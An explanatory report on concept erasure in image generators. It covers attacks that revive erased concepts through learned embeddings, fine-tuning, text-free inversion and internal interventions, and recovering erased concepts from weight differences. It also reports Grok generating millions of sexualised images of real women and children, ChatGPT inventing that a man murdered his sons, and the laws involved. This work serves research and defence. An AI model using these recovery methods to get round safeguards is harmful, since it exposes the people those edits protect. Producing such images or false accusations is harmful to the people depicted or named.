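Pham and colleagues tested whether a flexible enough input could make a model draw something it had never learned, since these results would then be weak evidence of what the edited models had kept. They trained two small models on handwritten digits and left one digit out of the second model's data. Inversion worked much worse for the missing digit. Embeddings learned on an edited model also made the original Stable Diffusion draw the concept. Pham and colleagues concluded that the erasure methods act like filters on the input, and that the concept stays in the model and can still be reached through a different input embedding.

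### Further training on other pictures

Pham and colleagues excluded changes to the weights because anyone with enough pictures of a concept can train it back into a model. Later work found that the pictures do not have to show the concept. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the model on randomly chosen pictures of other celebrities. They did the same with cars, ships and birds, using pictures of other objects. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased celebrity or object, for four of the seven methods they tested.

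| Method | Celebrities, after erasure | Celebrities, after fine-tuning | Objects, after erasure | Objects, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

UCE also seemed stable on violence, self-harm, hate and harassment, where the share of unsafe pictures went from 65 to 67 percent. This is a weak result because UCE had left most of the unsafe content in place. Suriyakumar and colleagues also found cases in which a fine-tuned model drew an erased object when asked for something else, such as a car when asked for an airplane. This happened with UCE, ESD and MACE in at least one test each.

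Other celebrities have something in common with the erased ones. George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) chose their training pictures more deliberately in *The Illusion of Unlearning*. After erasing golf balls, they fine-tuned the model on ten other subjects in turn, from golf clubs to piano keyboards, with 50 pictures of each. A classifier screened out any picture that contained a golf ball. Recognition of golf balls rose from 0 to 54 percent with ESD, from 1 to 11 percent with UCE, and from 0 to 4 percent with Receler, a method designed to be more reliable. Nudity returned more readily, rising from 16 to 70 percent with MACE and from 0 to 61 percent with Receler, compared with 95 percent in the unedited model. The MACE figure may be too high, because the CLIP score barely moved.

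Suriyakumar and colleagues explain the return with a simplified linear model of a diffusion generator. Erasure sets to zero whatever the weights do along certain directions, the ones that carry the concept. Fine-tuning then pushes the weights along directions that depend on the new pictures. Unless the two sets of directions are exactly at right angles, which is unlikely in practice, part of that push goes into the erased directions. The resulting change in the weights there is at least

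2 √(1 − α) √γ / (α λ + 1 − α)

Here γ measures the overlap between the two sets of directions, α is the picture's share in the mixture of picture and noise that the model trains on, and λ is how much the new pictures vary along the erased directions. If α is 0.9 and γ is 0.01, which corresponds to directions about 84 degrees apart, the minimum change is 0.06 when λ is 1 and 0.33 when λ is 0.1. Pictures that have little to do with the concept probably vary little along its directions, so a small overlap can still have a large effect. Real generators are not linear, and the formula doesn't predict how much of a concept returns in any of them.

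Retraining Stable Diffusion without a concept to see how it responds to the same fine-tuning would be very expensive. *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025) reports this comparison for image classifiers. After unlearning, accuracy on the forget set was about 50 percent. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone raised it to nearly 100 percent, while a model retrained from scratch without the forget set stayed at 50 percent after the same fine-tuning. The extra accuracy must have come from something that unlearning had left in the weights.

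A company that downloads a model and fine-tunes it for its own products could unknowingly restore concepts that the original developer had erased. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether the original developer should have to erase problematic concepts irrevocably or whether responsibility passes to whoever fine-tunes the model, but they don't answer the question.

### An audit of the model's internal activity

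In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (November 2026), Shi, Wei and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to examine the internal activity of erased models. These small networks learn to represent a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. Researchers hope that individual features correspond to things people can recognise.

They trained the autoencoders on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. Then they ran the original and an erased model on pairs of prompts that differed only in the concept, such as a cat or a dog in the same scene, and picked 30 features whose response to the erased concept had weakened. While the erased model drew new scenes, they added the original model's values for those features to its activity. As a control, they added the same values to randomly chosen features. They counted a case as recovered if a detector found the concept at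 least 20 percentage points more often than in the control and a statistical test also favoured the chosen features.

Testing six erasure methods on 13 concepts gave 78 combinations, of which 67 had enough successful erasures to audit. The erased concept came back in 40 of those 67. It returned in 26 of the 28 combinations involving objects or nudity, but in only 14 of the 39 involving artistic styles or copyrighted characters and logos.

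These counts are probably too high. Shi and colleagues used two methods of choosing where to intervene, which recovered 22 and 37 cases separately, and counted a case if either method worked on the same test scenes. The detector also accepted fragments, such as cat fur without a cat. In the main experiment, it found cats in 76 percent of pictures after erasure with UCE. When the researchers fixed the procedure in advance and generated new pictures, it found cats in 7 of 48, compared with none of 48 in the control. Human raters judged a sample from the same case more favourably, finding a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 pictures, compared with 1 of 20 in the control. A trial on Flux showed little difference, with 11 of 48 against 8 of 48.

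The audit's results are also hard to interpret because the added values came from the original model and can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. The audit suggests that the erased model can still turn a "cat" signal into a cat, but it can't show whether the erased model kept any such signal of its own. A failed recovery doesn't prove removal either. Shi and colleagues found that a cruder intervention, which adds the average difference in activity without splitting it into features, brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner in cases where adding the chosen features mostly had not.

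### Cutting the path or losing the ability

Most of these results probably occur because the editing breaks the link between the words and the picture but leaves the model able to draw it. UCE changes only the cross-attention layers, as does ESD when it erases a style. The layers that turn a rough latent into a detailed picture are unchanged, and an unusual embedding or a signal added further inside the network can still reach them.

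If this is right, an edited model should still draw the concept when no text is involved. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test this in *VisualErase* by working back from a picture of the concept to a starting point from which the model can redraw it with an empty prompt. After UCE had erased nudity, ordinary prompts produced none, but the text-free test succeeded in 41.5 percent of cases, close to the 42.4 percent for unedited Stable Diffusion. After ESD had erased Van Gogh's style, the test succeeded in 60 percent of cases, compared with 76 percent before editing. Image classifiers show a similar pattern. According to *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, many unlearning methods appear to work mainly because a classifier's last layer no longer lines up with the features that feed it.

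Some methods may destroy a model's ability to draw a concept rather than just steer the model away from it, a distinction Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) make in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* They erased ten objects and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, with seven methods, then tried several ways of getting them back. They measured the results by how often a classifier recognised the concept. The methods included STEREO, which alternates between searching for inputs that revive the concept and erasing it again, and RECE, which repeats edits like UCE's on embeddings that still produce the concept. They also included the task vector method, which trains the model towards the concept and then moves the weights in the opposite direction, and plain gradient ascent.

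| Method | Ordinary prompt | Learned embedding | Finishing a picture the original model began | Extra noise while drawing | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD, cross-attention layers | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD, other layers | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
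| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

The methods perform similarly on the ordinary prompts but fall into two groups on the learned embeddings. Most of the concept returned after UCE, RECE and the cross-attention version of ESD. Very little returned after the last three methods in the table, but they damaged unrelated concepts much more. Lu and colleagues also looked at what the models drew instead. After gradient ascent or the task vector method, the models drew one consistent substitute, as one would expect if generation were still guided toward the concept but could only reach its nearest neighbour. After ESD, the substitutes varied.

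The groups overlap. The task vector model resisted learned embeddings, but it could still fill in a masked part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* recognisably. STEREO completed 21 percent of the half-finished pictures, although some of the information about the concept came from the pictures themselves. The extra noise sometimes brought back a church where the more elaborate searches had failed. Xiang and colleagues' text-free test recovered an erased celebrity from STEREO in 94 percent of cases, against 100 percent for the original model, so STEREO seems to steer away from concepts more than the learned embeddings suggested.

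Lu and colleagues also searched for ordinary text that would bring erased concepts back. In models edited with UCE, this succeeded in 27 percent of cases, while a learned embedding succeeded in 71 percent. Someone who can only type prompts into a company's service is therefore less likely to succeed than someone who has downloaded the weights.

UCE does badly in this comparison but best in the experiments with further training. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE is stable because it maps a celebrity's name directly to a broader idea, such as "a celebrity". Training on other celebrities does little to undo that link, so the name stays disconnected from the face, but the model can still produce the face if someone finds another way to elicit it. Surviving fine-tuning is therefore not evidence that a concept has been removed, and a developer worried about accidental return might reasonably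 choose a different method from a developer worried about deliberate recovery.

### Finding out what a developer erased

People who try to recover an erased concept usually know what it was. In *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (October 2026), Deng, Li and colleagues considered a developer who edits a public model and releases the result without disclosing which concepts were erased. They asked whether an outsider with the weights of both the original and edited models could identify those concepts.

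The two-number example of a UCE edit shows why this might be possible. The edit replaced the identity matrix with [0, 0.75; 1, 0.25], and subtracting the old matrix from the new one gives [−1, 0.75; 1, −0.75]. Multiplying the erased concept, (1, 0), by this difference gives a vector of length 1.41. The length is 0.49 for the unlisted neighbour, (0.8, 0.6), and exactly 0 for the preserved concept. Someone with a list of candidate words could use the difference to see which of them the edit moved most.

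Deng and colleagues' program, TRACER, applies the same principle to full-size models without generating any pictures. A test counts as a success only if TRACER names every erased concept and no others. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, with up to 20 objects erased at once, it succeeded in 94 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the setting. On two video generators, the range was 90 to 100 percent. It also identified every concept erased by STEREO and by two other methods intended to make recovery harder.

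An edited model's behaviour can also reveal which concept was erased, but less reliably. Deng and colleagues compared pictures from the original and edited models for each of 1,000 candidate names. This identified a single concept erased by UCE 92 percent of the time, but found only 37 percent of the concepts when five had been erased, even though the researchers had specified that there were five.

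Deng and colleagues motivate the work with the example of a provider who erases a few people to protect their privacy. The original model may be able to draw many thousands of people, and nothing in it marks the ones who objected. An edited release can reveal who they are, which could help a harasser choose whose likeness to try to recover. The main tests were on everyday objects, and TRACER can identify only concepts on its list of candidates. A list of ordinary words would miss most private names, but someone who already suspected that a particular person had been erased could presumably add the name.

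For many private people, the edit might also achieve little. If someone appears in only a dozen training pictures, far fewer than Verma and colleagues estimate a recognisable imitation requires, the model probably couldn't generate their likeness before the edit, and the edit may only leave a record of their request. A developer can prevent people from comparing the edited and unedited weights by never releasing the unedited ones, but it is too late to do this for models that are already public.

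### More robust erasure

To counter these attacks, AdvUnlearn and STEREO look for inputs that revive the concept and include them in the erasure training. Xiang and colleagues developed VisualErase, which changes how the model draws instead of what it does with particular words. They began with pictures that show the concept and made an edited copy of each without it, for example by adding clothes to a nude figure or replacing a celebrity's face with an invented one. Training then steers the model from a noisy version of the original towards the edited copy.

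To see how, write the noisy latent as z = α·s + σ·ε, where s is the original picture's latent, ε is the noise, and α and σ set the proportions. If the model predicts noise ε̂, its implied clean picture is (z − σ·ε̂)/α. Setting this equal to r, the latent of the edited copy, gives the training target:

target = (z − α·r) / σ

Suppose one number in the latent is 1 in the original picture and 0.2 in the edited copy, with α = 0.8, σ = 0.6 and ε = 0.5. Then z is 1.1. The target in ordinary training would be 0.5, which leads back to 1, but the new target is about 1.57, which leads to 0.2. VisualErase trains the model towards this new target both with the picture's caption and with an empty prompt. It also trains the model to match the original model on the edited copies.

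Xiang and colleagues ran the text-free test and six attacks that use altered text or learned embeddings. The table shows the highest success rate among the six attacks, the rate for the text-free test, and FID, where lower is better.

| Method | Van Gogh, altered text | Van Gogh, no text | Van Gogh, FID | Nudity, altered text | Nudity, no text | Nudity, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 96% | 76% | 14.0 | 70.5% | 42.4% | 14.0 |
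| ESD | 32% | 60% | 14.5 | 46.5% | 39.0% | 13.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 44% | 68% | 14.1 | 49.3% | 44.9% | 15.4 |
| STEREO | 4% | 46% | 15.8 | 1.1% | 47.5% | 15.7 |
| VisualErase | 0% | 0% | 14.7 | 0.1% | 0% | 15.5 |

AdvUnlearn blocks nearly all attacks that search for text, and its high attack success rates come from attacks that use learned embeddings. STEREO blocks those too. Neither prevents recovery of the concept without text, as one would expect if both act mainly on the link between words and images. STEREO seems to do only modest damage when measured by FID, but Lu and colleagues found that a classifier recognised unrelated concepts in only 53 percent of its pictures, compared with 75 percent for UCE. In the celebrity test, STEREO's FID rose to 18.3.

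Xiang and colleagues also trained versions of VisualErase with some parts removed. Without the empty-prompt training, the text-free test still recovered Van Gogh's style in 66 percent of cases, so training on captions alone had left most of the ability intact. Without the training that preserves the edited copies, the FID rose from 14.7 to 22.0. The full method took 14 minutes to erase Van Gogh's style on one high-end graphics processor, about half the time STEREO took.

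There are still reasons to be cautious about the zeros. The same researchers devised the text-free test, and the empty-prompt training targets exactly the weakness it exposes. They tested one artist, one celebrity and nudity, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured damage on everyday captions, which tend to miss the loss of closely related concepts. VisualErase also needs pictures of the concept to be erased, whereas ESD needs only a word.

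There is less evidence that erasure can survive later fine-tuning. Receler's erasure of golf balls held up well, but its erasure of nudity did not. *From Dormant to Deleted* found that certain properties of the weights predict whether an unlearned classifier will resist relearning, and proposed training that encourages them. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) aims for lasting erasure in image generators. Xiang and colleagues' seven attacks don't change the weights, so their results don't show whether VisualErase would survive ordinary further training.

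## Sexualised images of real people

Researchers mostly test concept erasure with prompts that name an artist, a celebrity or an object. Around the turn of 2026, however, an image generator did harm on a large scale by altering photographs that users supplied. Users asked Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to sexualise photographs of women and children. Grok posted the altered pictures publicly from its account on X, the social network that xAI also owned.

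### What Grok produced

The requests surged after 31 December 2025, when Musk shared an altered picture of himself. In the nine days to 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated that at least 41 percent of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women. They used one AI model to find pictures containing women in a set of 525,000 of the images and another to classify whether those pictures were sexual, and they checked a selection by hand.

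The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classified 12,995 of them as sexualised and estimated that about 3 million of all 4.6 million images were sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. This estimate is higher partly because the Center also counted men and children. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which suggests more than 23,000 overall. With a count that small, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

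Neither total is a count of victims. The Center's definition of a sexualised image included people in underwear or swimwear, and Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* noted that the Center had not examined the original photographs or requests, or established who had consented. Some users may have altered pictures of themselves. Even so, the numbers are very large. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the biggest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

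### What the company and the regulators did

By 3 January, Grok's account had posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards", Fatimah (2026) reported for the German broadcaster DW in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. The chatbot's post was not a company statement, and xAI did not answer the New York Times's request for comment. On 8 January, X restricted image generation by Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. The following week, it announced that nobody could ask the account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of people in similar garments, and that its separate app and website still allowed sexual content.

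Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January. In October 2026, it said that xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, had also blocked sexualised images of real people in the standalone Grok service around the time the investigation began. This fits the newspaper's account only if the block came later in January or applied only in some countries. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on the platform. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when the user said that the subject had not consented.

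No regulator in the UK or the EU has yet ruled on the episode. Ofcom has finished gathering evidence and is deciding whether X failed in its duties. If it has reasonable grounds to think so, it will issue a provisional view, and X can then reply. The European Commission's investigation of X also remains open, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). India, Malaysia and the United States started investigations too.

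### Users, services and makers

The law on sexualised images of real people places different duties on the person who requests one, the service that carries it and the company that built the model.

Criminal law mostly applies to the user. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly share, or threaten to share, intimate images of someone without their consent. Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) explains that the penalties cover deepfakes as well as real photographs. In England and Wales, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further by making it an offence to create such an image of an adult or ask someone else to create one. An EU directive from 2024 gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making sexual deepfakes and publishing them.

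Laws on child abuse material are stricter, and possessing it is generally a crime too. British law has covered "pseudo-photographs" since 1994, US federal law covers computer-made images that look like a real child, and a 2011 EU directive covers realistic images. These laws can apply to companies as well as users. American services must report such material once they know of it, but they have no general duty to search for it.

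Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has also required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a request from the person shown. Victims can report a platform that misses this deadline to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains. The duty covers deepfakes and copies, according to FTC guidance that the Kansas news site Hays Post republished in September. The day after the requirement took effect, Newsroom America reported that the FTC had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. The removal duty helps people who know that an image exists, but it does not require model makers to prevent new ones.

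The UK's Online Safety Act requires services like X to assess the risk of illegal content, act on reports and remove what is illegal. However, Ofcom could not investigate the creation of images in the standalone Grok service because the Act covers chatbots only in part, so the changes there came from negotiation. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports. She questions whether Europe needs a new ban when it has not enforced this duty. But the duty applies only to the largest platforms, and most tools that undress people are small. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, describes one kind that asks for an e-mail address and an ordinary portrait and makes the first few pictures for free.

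In the EU, the maker now has a duty of its own under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It also bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce it, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the day it took effect, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing about such apps on their services.

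A company may not offer a system whose purpose is to make this material. The maker of a general system such as Grok breaks the ban only if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result without "significant technical modification" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Under the recitals, which explain the regulation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The recitals list data cleaning, refusal training, output filters and abuse detection as examples. Unlearning is not among them, but the list is open-ended.

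The ban also covers organisations that use a system to make such material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a private capacity, so criminal law still has to deal with most individual users.

Many of Grok's pictures would probably be lawful under the new ban, because the Center's count included swimwear and the ban exempts partly nude depictions that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. Vergnolle describes the 23,000 images of children as child sexual abuse material, but the Center's category was broader than the legal definition, and an unknown share would meet that definition.

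Minnesota has also passed a law against the tools themselves, and xAI sued to block it. Masnick, who writes the technology blog Techdirt and has little sympathy for Grok, argued in July 2026 that the law was clearly unconstitutional because it was too broad.

### What unlearning could have prevented

If xAI had erased every affected person from Grok's weights beforehand, it would have made almost no difference, because an editing model takes the face from the photograph it is given. In transformer-based generators, the photograph usually becomes a set of tokens that pass through the attention layers together with the text. The model needs only a general ability to carry a face from one picture to another, and erasing particular people leaves that ability intact. Many of the people in the altered photographs were ordinary users of X. If Verma and colleagues are right that a model needs a few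 hundred pictures of a person to imitate them recognisably, the weights probably contained no usable likeness of most of them.

Erasing nudity would have been more useful, because it acts on the harmful part of the picture whoever the subject is. It also suits a service like Grok better than the open-weight models in most experiments, because Grok runs on the company's servers and its users cannot fine-tune the weights or feed in learned embeddings. In models edited with UCE, Lu and colleagues revived erased concepts much less often with ordinary text than with learned embeddings. But a photograph gives a model much more information than text does. Xiang and colleagues used no text at all and recovered nudity from a model edited with UCE almost as often as from the unedited model. An edit that works mainly on words would therefore probably have protected few people.

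Erasing nudity from a model would also have failed to prevent much of what Grok produced, because the model could still have put people in swimwear. Erasing swimwear too would affect sports pictures and clothing catalogues. X ran into the same problem when it tried to define revealing clothing for its own rule.

Erasing nudity also blocks uses that are legal and sometimes valuable. The EU ban still allows medical simulations, mammograms and virtual clothes fitting with the person's consent, nudes that do not show an identifiable person, and artistic works that are not realistic. The legal test depends largely on who is in the picture and whether they agreed. Consent isn't visible in an image, so no change to a model's weights can make that distinction. A service can do a little better because it can ask for consent. Under the recitals, systems intended to make intimate images are expected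 to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the subject's consent.

How much the lost uses matter depends on the product. A chatbot attached to a social network loses little if it can't draw a life model, and a medical school can use a specialised generator. Erasing nudity from an open-weight model that many developers build on is harder to justify, because their products would all lose those uses too, and a developer who wanted nudity back could restore it by fine-tuning.

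### Combining what a model learned separately

Even if a developer deletes every child abuse image from the training data, the finished model may still be able to make new ones. Image generators can combine things they learned from different pictures, such as a teapot and the moon. A model that has learned what children look like and what adult nudity looks like, both of which it can learn from lawful pictures, may combine those too.

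If the forget set is the abuse images, a model retrained without them is a perfect result under the formal definition of unlearning, even if it can still produce the same kind of image by combining concepts learned from other images. A developer can therefore meet a demand to remove data and leave the dangerous ability in place.

A developer can remove a generator's ability to make sexualised images of children by removing its ability to draw either children or adult nudity. Adult nudity is the obvious choice, because a generator that can't draw children would be useless for schoolbooks and family pictures. Losing adult nudity seems acceptable for a general consumer product, though the removal may be incomplete, as it was in Stable Diffusion 2.0.

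A developer might prefer to erase only the combination of sexual content and real people, but UCE-style editing is badly suited to this because a matrix that leaves two embeddings unchanged also leaves their sum unchanged. Text encoders do more than add words together, so such an edit may have some effect, but it would tend either to leave the combination partly intact or to damage the model's handling of the separate concepts. A hosted service can use a classifier to check finished images for the combination, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the classifier out.

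Testing is also difficult because the usual method can be illegal. Researchers test for nudity by generating thousands of pictures and counting detections, but doing the same for child abuse material would be a crime in many places, even if the tester deleted every picture afterwards. The EU regulation makes an exception for testing whether a system complies with the ban, but only where national law already recognises such a defence. Elsewhere, developers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests for adult nudity.

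### Erasing many named people

Model weights contain recognisable likenesses of celebrities and politicians, which a user can get by typing a name. Erasing a likeness has some value, since anyone who wants to make pictures of that person then has to find a photograph first. But erasing many people's likenesses is difficult in practice, because the edits interfere with one another and reduce general quality as they accumulate.

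MACE, which researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore published in 2024, was an early attempt to erase up to 100 concepts at once. This is hard partly because a text encoder mixes the meaning of each word into its neighbours, so the other words in a prompt still carry traces of a name after the name itself no longer produces the person's likeness. MACE first edits the cross-attention matrices to remove those traces. It then trains a small add-on to the weights for each person and merges the add-ons with a formula designed to limit interference between them.

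Suriyakumar and colleagues used MACE to erase 100 celebrities from a model, after which 4.2 percent of pictures showed the erased person. Fine-tuning the model on other celebrities raised that share to 39.1 percent. UCE held up better in the same tests, but learned embeddings easily bring back what it erases.

Later work has put more effort into keeping the model able to draw everyone else. GEM, the 2026 method from Grebe and colleagues for newer generators, kept 75 percent of the other celebrities recognisable in one test, a large improvement on earlier methods. The remaining quarter were not recognisable, though the unedited model may already have drawn some of them badly. Such results may not extend from a hundred names to several thousand. When Gandikota and colleagues erased 500 artists with UCE, the model stopped drawing what people asked for.

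These experiments also provide little evidence about private people. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) lists the face collections used to test identity unlearning. Most are of celebrities, including CelebA, with 202,599 pictures, and MillionCelebs, with 18.8 million pictures of 636,000 people. For a private person with few pictures online, mass erasure has little to remove, and the danger comes from somebody who already has photographs of them.

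### Bringing a person back with a few photographs

Someone with an open-weight model can also teach it a new face. Personalisation techniques, available since 2022, fine-tune a generator on a handful of pictures of one subject so that it can draw that subject in new settings. People use them for pets, products and portraits of themselves, but they work equally well on a person whom the original developer erased from the model.

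Personalisation needs only a handful of pictures, whereas Verma and colleagues' estimate of 200 to 600 applies to the original training, in which one person's pictures are scattered among billions of others and their captions often name somebody else or nobody. Personalisation repeats the same few pictures under one label. The model has also already learned from millions of other people how faces change with age, light and angle, so it only has to learn which face goes with the label.

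Even perfect unlearning would not stop a model from relearning a person's face through fine-tuning on pictures of them. A model retrained from scratch without any pictures of the person would still have learned the general features of faces, and should learn the new face about as easily. Relearning of this kind is therefore not evidence that the unlearning failed. The return of erased celebrities after fine-tuning on pictures of other people is stronger evidence of failure, because those pictures don't show the celebrities.

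Sarwar and colleagues describe defences that act on the photographs or on the fine-tuning. One kind adds a small change to a picture before its owner publishes it, so that a model trained on the picture learns the face badly. The change must be small enough that the picture still looks right, and it must survive common transformations of the file. This doesn't protect photographs already online, and potential victims have to do the work themselves. Another kind freezes the parts of a model that matter most for adapting it to new subjects. A company that offers personalisation as a service can enforce this, but someone who has downloaded the weights can train the frozen parts anyway.

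The EU ban doesn't settle who is responsible in that situation. A person who turns an open model into an undressing tool and offers it to others would probably count as the maker of a banned system. The original developer's position depends on whether fine-tuning on a few photographs is a "significant technical modification", which the regulation doesn't define. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

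## One person's request to be deleted from a chatbot

Sexual deepfakes usually start from a photograph, but a chatbot can harm someone when given only a name. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never held public office, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder the third, and had received Norway's maximum sentence of 21 years. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime, but the answer was right that he had three sons and that his home town was Trondheim, and the age gap it gave was close to the real one. According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, he was most scared that someone could read the answer and believe it.

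### The complaint

Holmen wrote to OpenAI and got a template answer, according to the *Complaint* (2025) by noyb, a Vienna privacy group. The group then took his case to Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, on 20 March 2025. It asked the authority to restrict the use of his data during the investigation, fine OpenAI, and order the company to delete the false output and fine-tune the model to give accurate results about him.

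The complaint relies on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which also applies in Norway. Article 5(1)(d) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. OpenAI warns users that its models may get facts about real people wrong, and noyb treats this warning as an admission that the models can't comply.

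By the time noyb filed its complaint, ChatGPT had begun to search the web and no longer called Holmen a murderer. Noyb argued that the false information remained in the system, according to an agency report that TRT World published as *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint*. This is hard to check from outside because web search puts pages about a person into the prompt. A chatbot can then give a better answer even if its weights would still lead it to invent a similar story without those pages.

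The case has since moved from Norway to Ireland. Under the GDPR, a company deals mostly with the regulator in the country where it has its main European base. For OpenAI, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. To keep the case in Norway, noyb had directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company and argued that the Dublin office mostly employed sales staff, but the Irish regulator was in charge by the end of June 2025. In late November 2026, 20 months after filing, noyb still listed the case as pending, with no entry after June 2025. An earlier complaint about ChatGPT's inaccuracy, which noyb filed in Austria in 2024, also ended up in Ireland.

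### Rights to erase and correct

The GDPR gives people the right to get a copy of their data, to have it corrected or erased, and to object to its use. The right to erasure applies only under certain conditions, for example if a company used the data unlawfully, or if the person objects and the company has no compelling reason to continue. A company normally has one month to respond and can take two more for complicated requests.

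These rights are hard to use if nobody can find the data. In June 2023, a person in the Netherlands asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data it had used to train its models. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI eventually answered that its training data had no index by person. It could search for a specific identifier, such as a verified email address, but this would not find every mention of someone. It found no instance of this person's address, and promised to filter their verified data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account. The regulator closed the case, with no change to existing models, when the person didn't reply to its last letter.

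California's Consumer Privacy Act gives residents the right to have larger businesses delete and correct their personal information. Businesses have 45 days to respond, which they can extend to 90. But the right to delete covers only information that a business collected from the person, and the Act excludes most publicly available information. A Californian can therefore ask OpenAI to delete their chats, but has a much weaker claim over a web page about them that OpenAI copied. Under a 2024 amendment, AB 1008, personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. This is clearer about models than anything in the GDPR, though it does not explain how to delete information from one.

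### Whether erasure reaches the weights

European regulators have disagreed about whether a person's rights extend to the model itself. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that they don't, because a language model stores no personal data. A model splits the name "Mia Müller" into the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller" and converts them into numbers. Training adjusts the relationships between fragments, so that in some contexts "Mü" is more likely to be followed by "ller" than by "he", which would make "Mühe", the German word for effort. In the Commissioner's view, these relationships describe language and not a woman called Mia Müller. The EU's Court of Justice has treated strings of digits as personal data, including internet addresses and vehicle identification numbers, but each of those codes points to a particular person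 or their property.

The Commissioner also addressed why models sometimes reproduce personal details from their training data, arguing that a match may be a coincidence and that proving otherwise requires access to the training data, which is rarely public. Extraction attacks also take expertise and money and may break German law, whereas the Court counts only lawful means of identification that don't take disproportionate effort. The Danish regulator had reached the same conclusion in 2023 by comparing a model to a statistical report.

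The argument from fragments seems weak, because it would apply equally to a printed letter, whose individual characters contain no information about anyone. The test should be whether the combination can be recovered. Cooper and colleagues extracted a whole novel almost word for word from a model's weights, and people routinely get politicians' birth dates from chatbots without using any attack. The argument from cost is better, at least for private people who appear only a few times in the training data.

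The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted a different test five months later. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about the people in its training data and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident, are both insignificant. Regulators must decide case by case, considering all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. A model built to provide information about people in its training data, such as one that imitates somebody's voice, can never be anonymous. The EDPB also noted that a model can produce inaccurate data through statistical inference.

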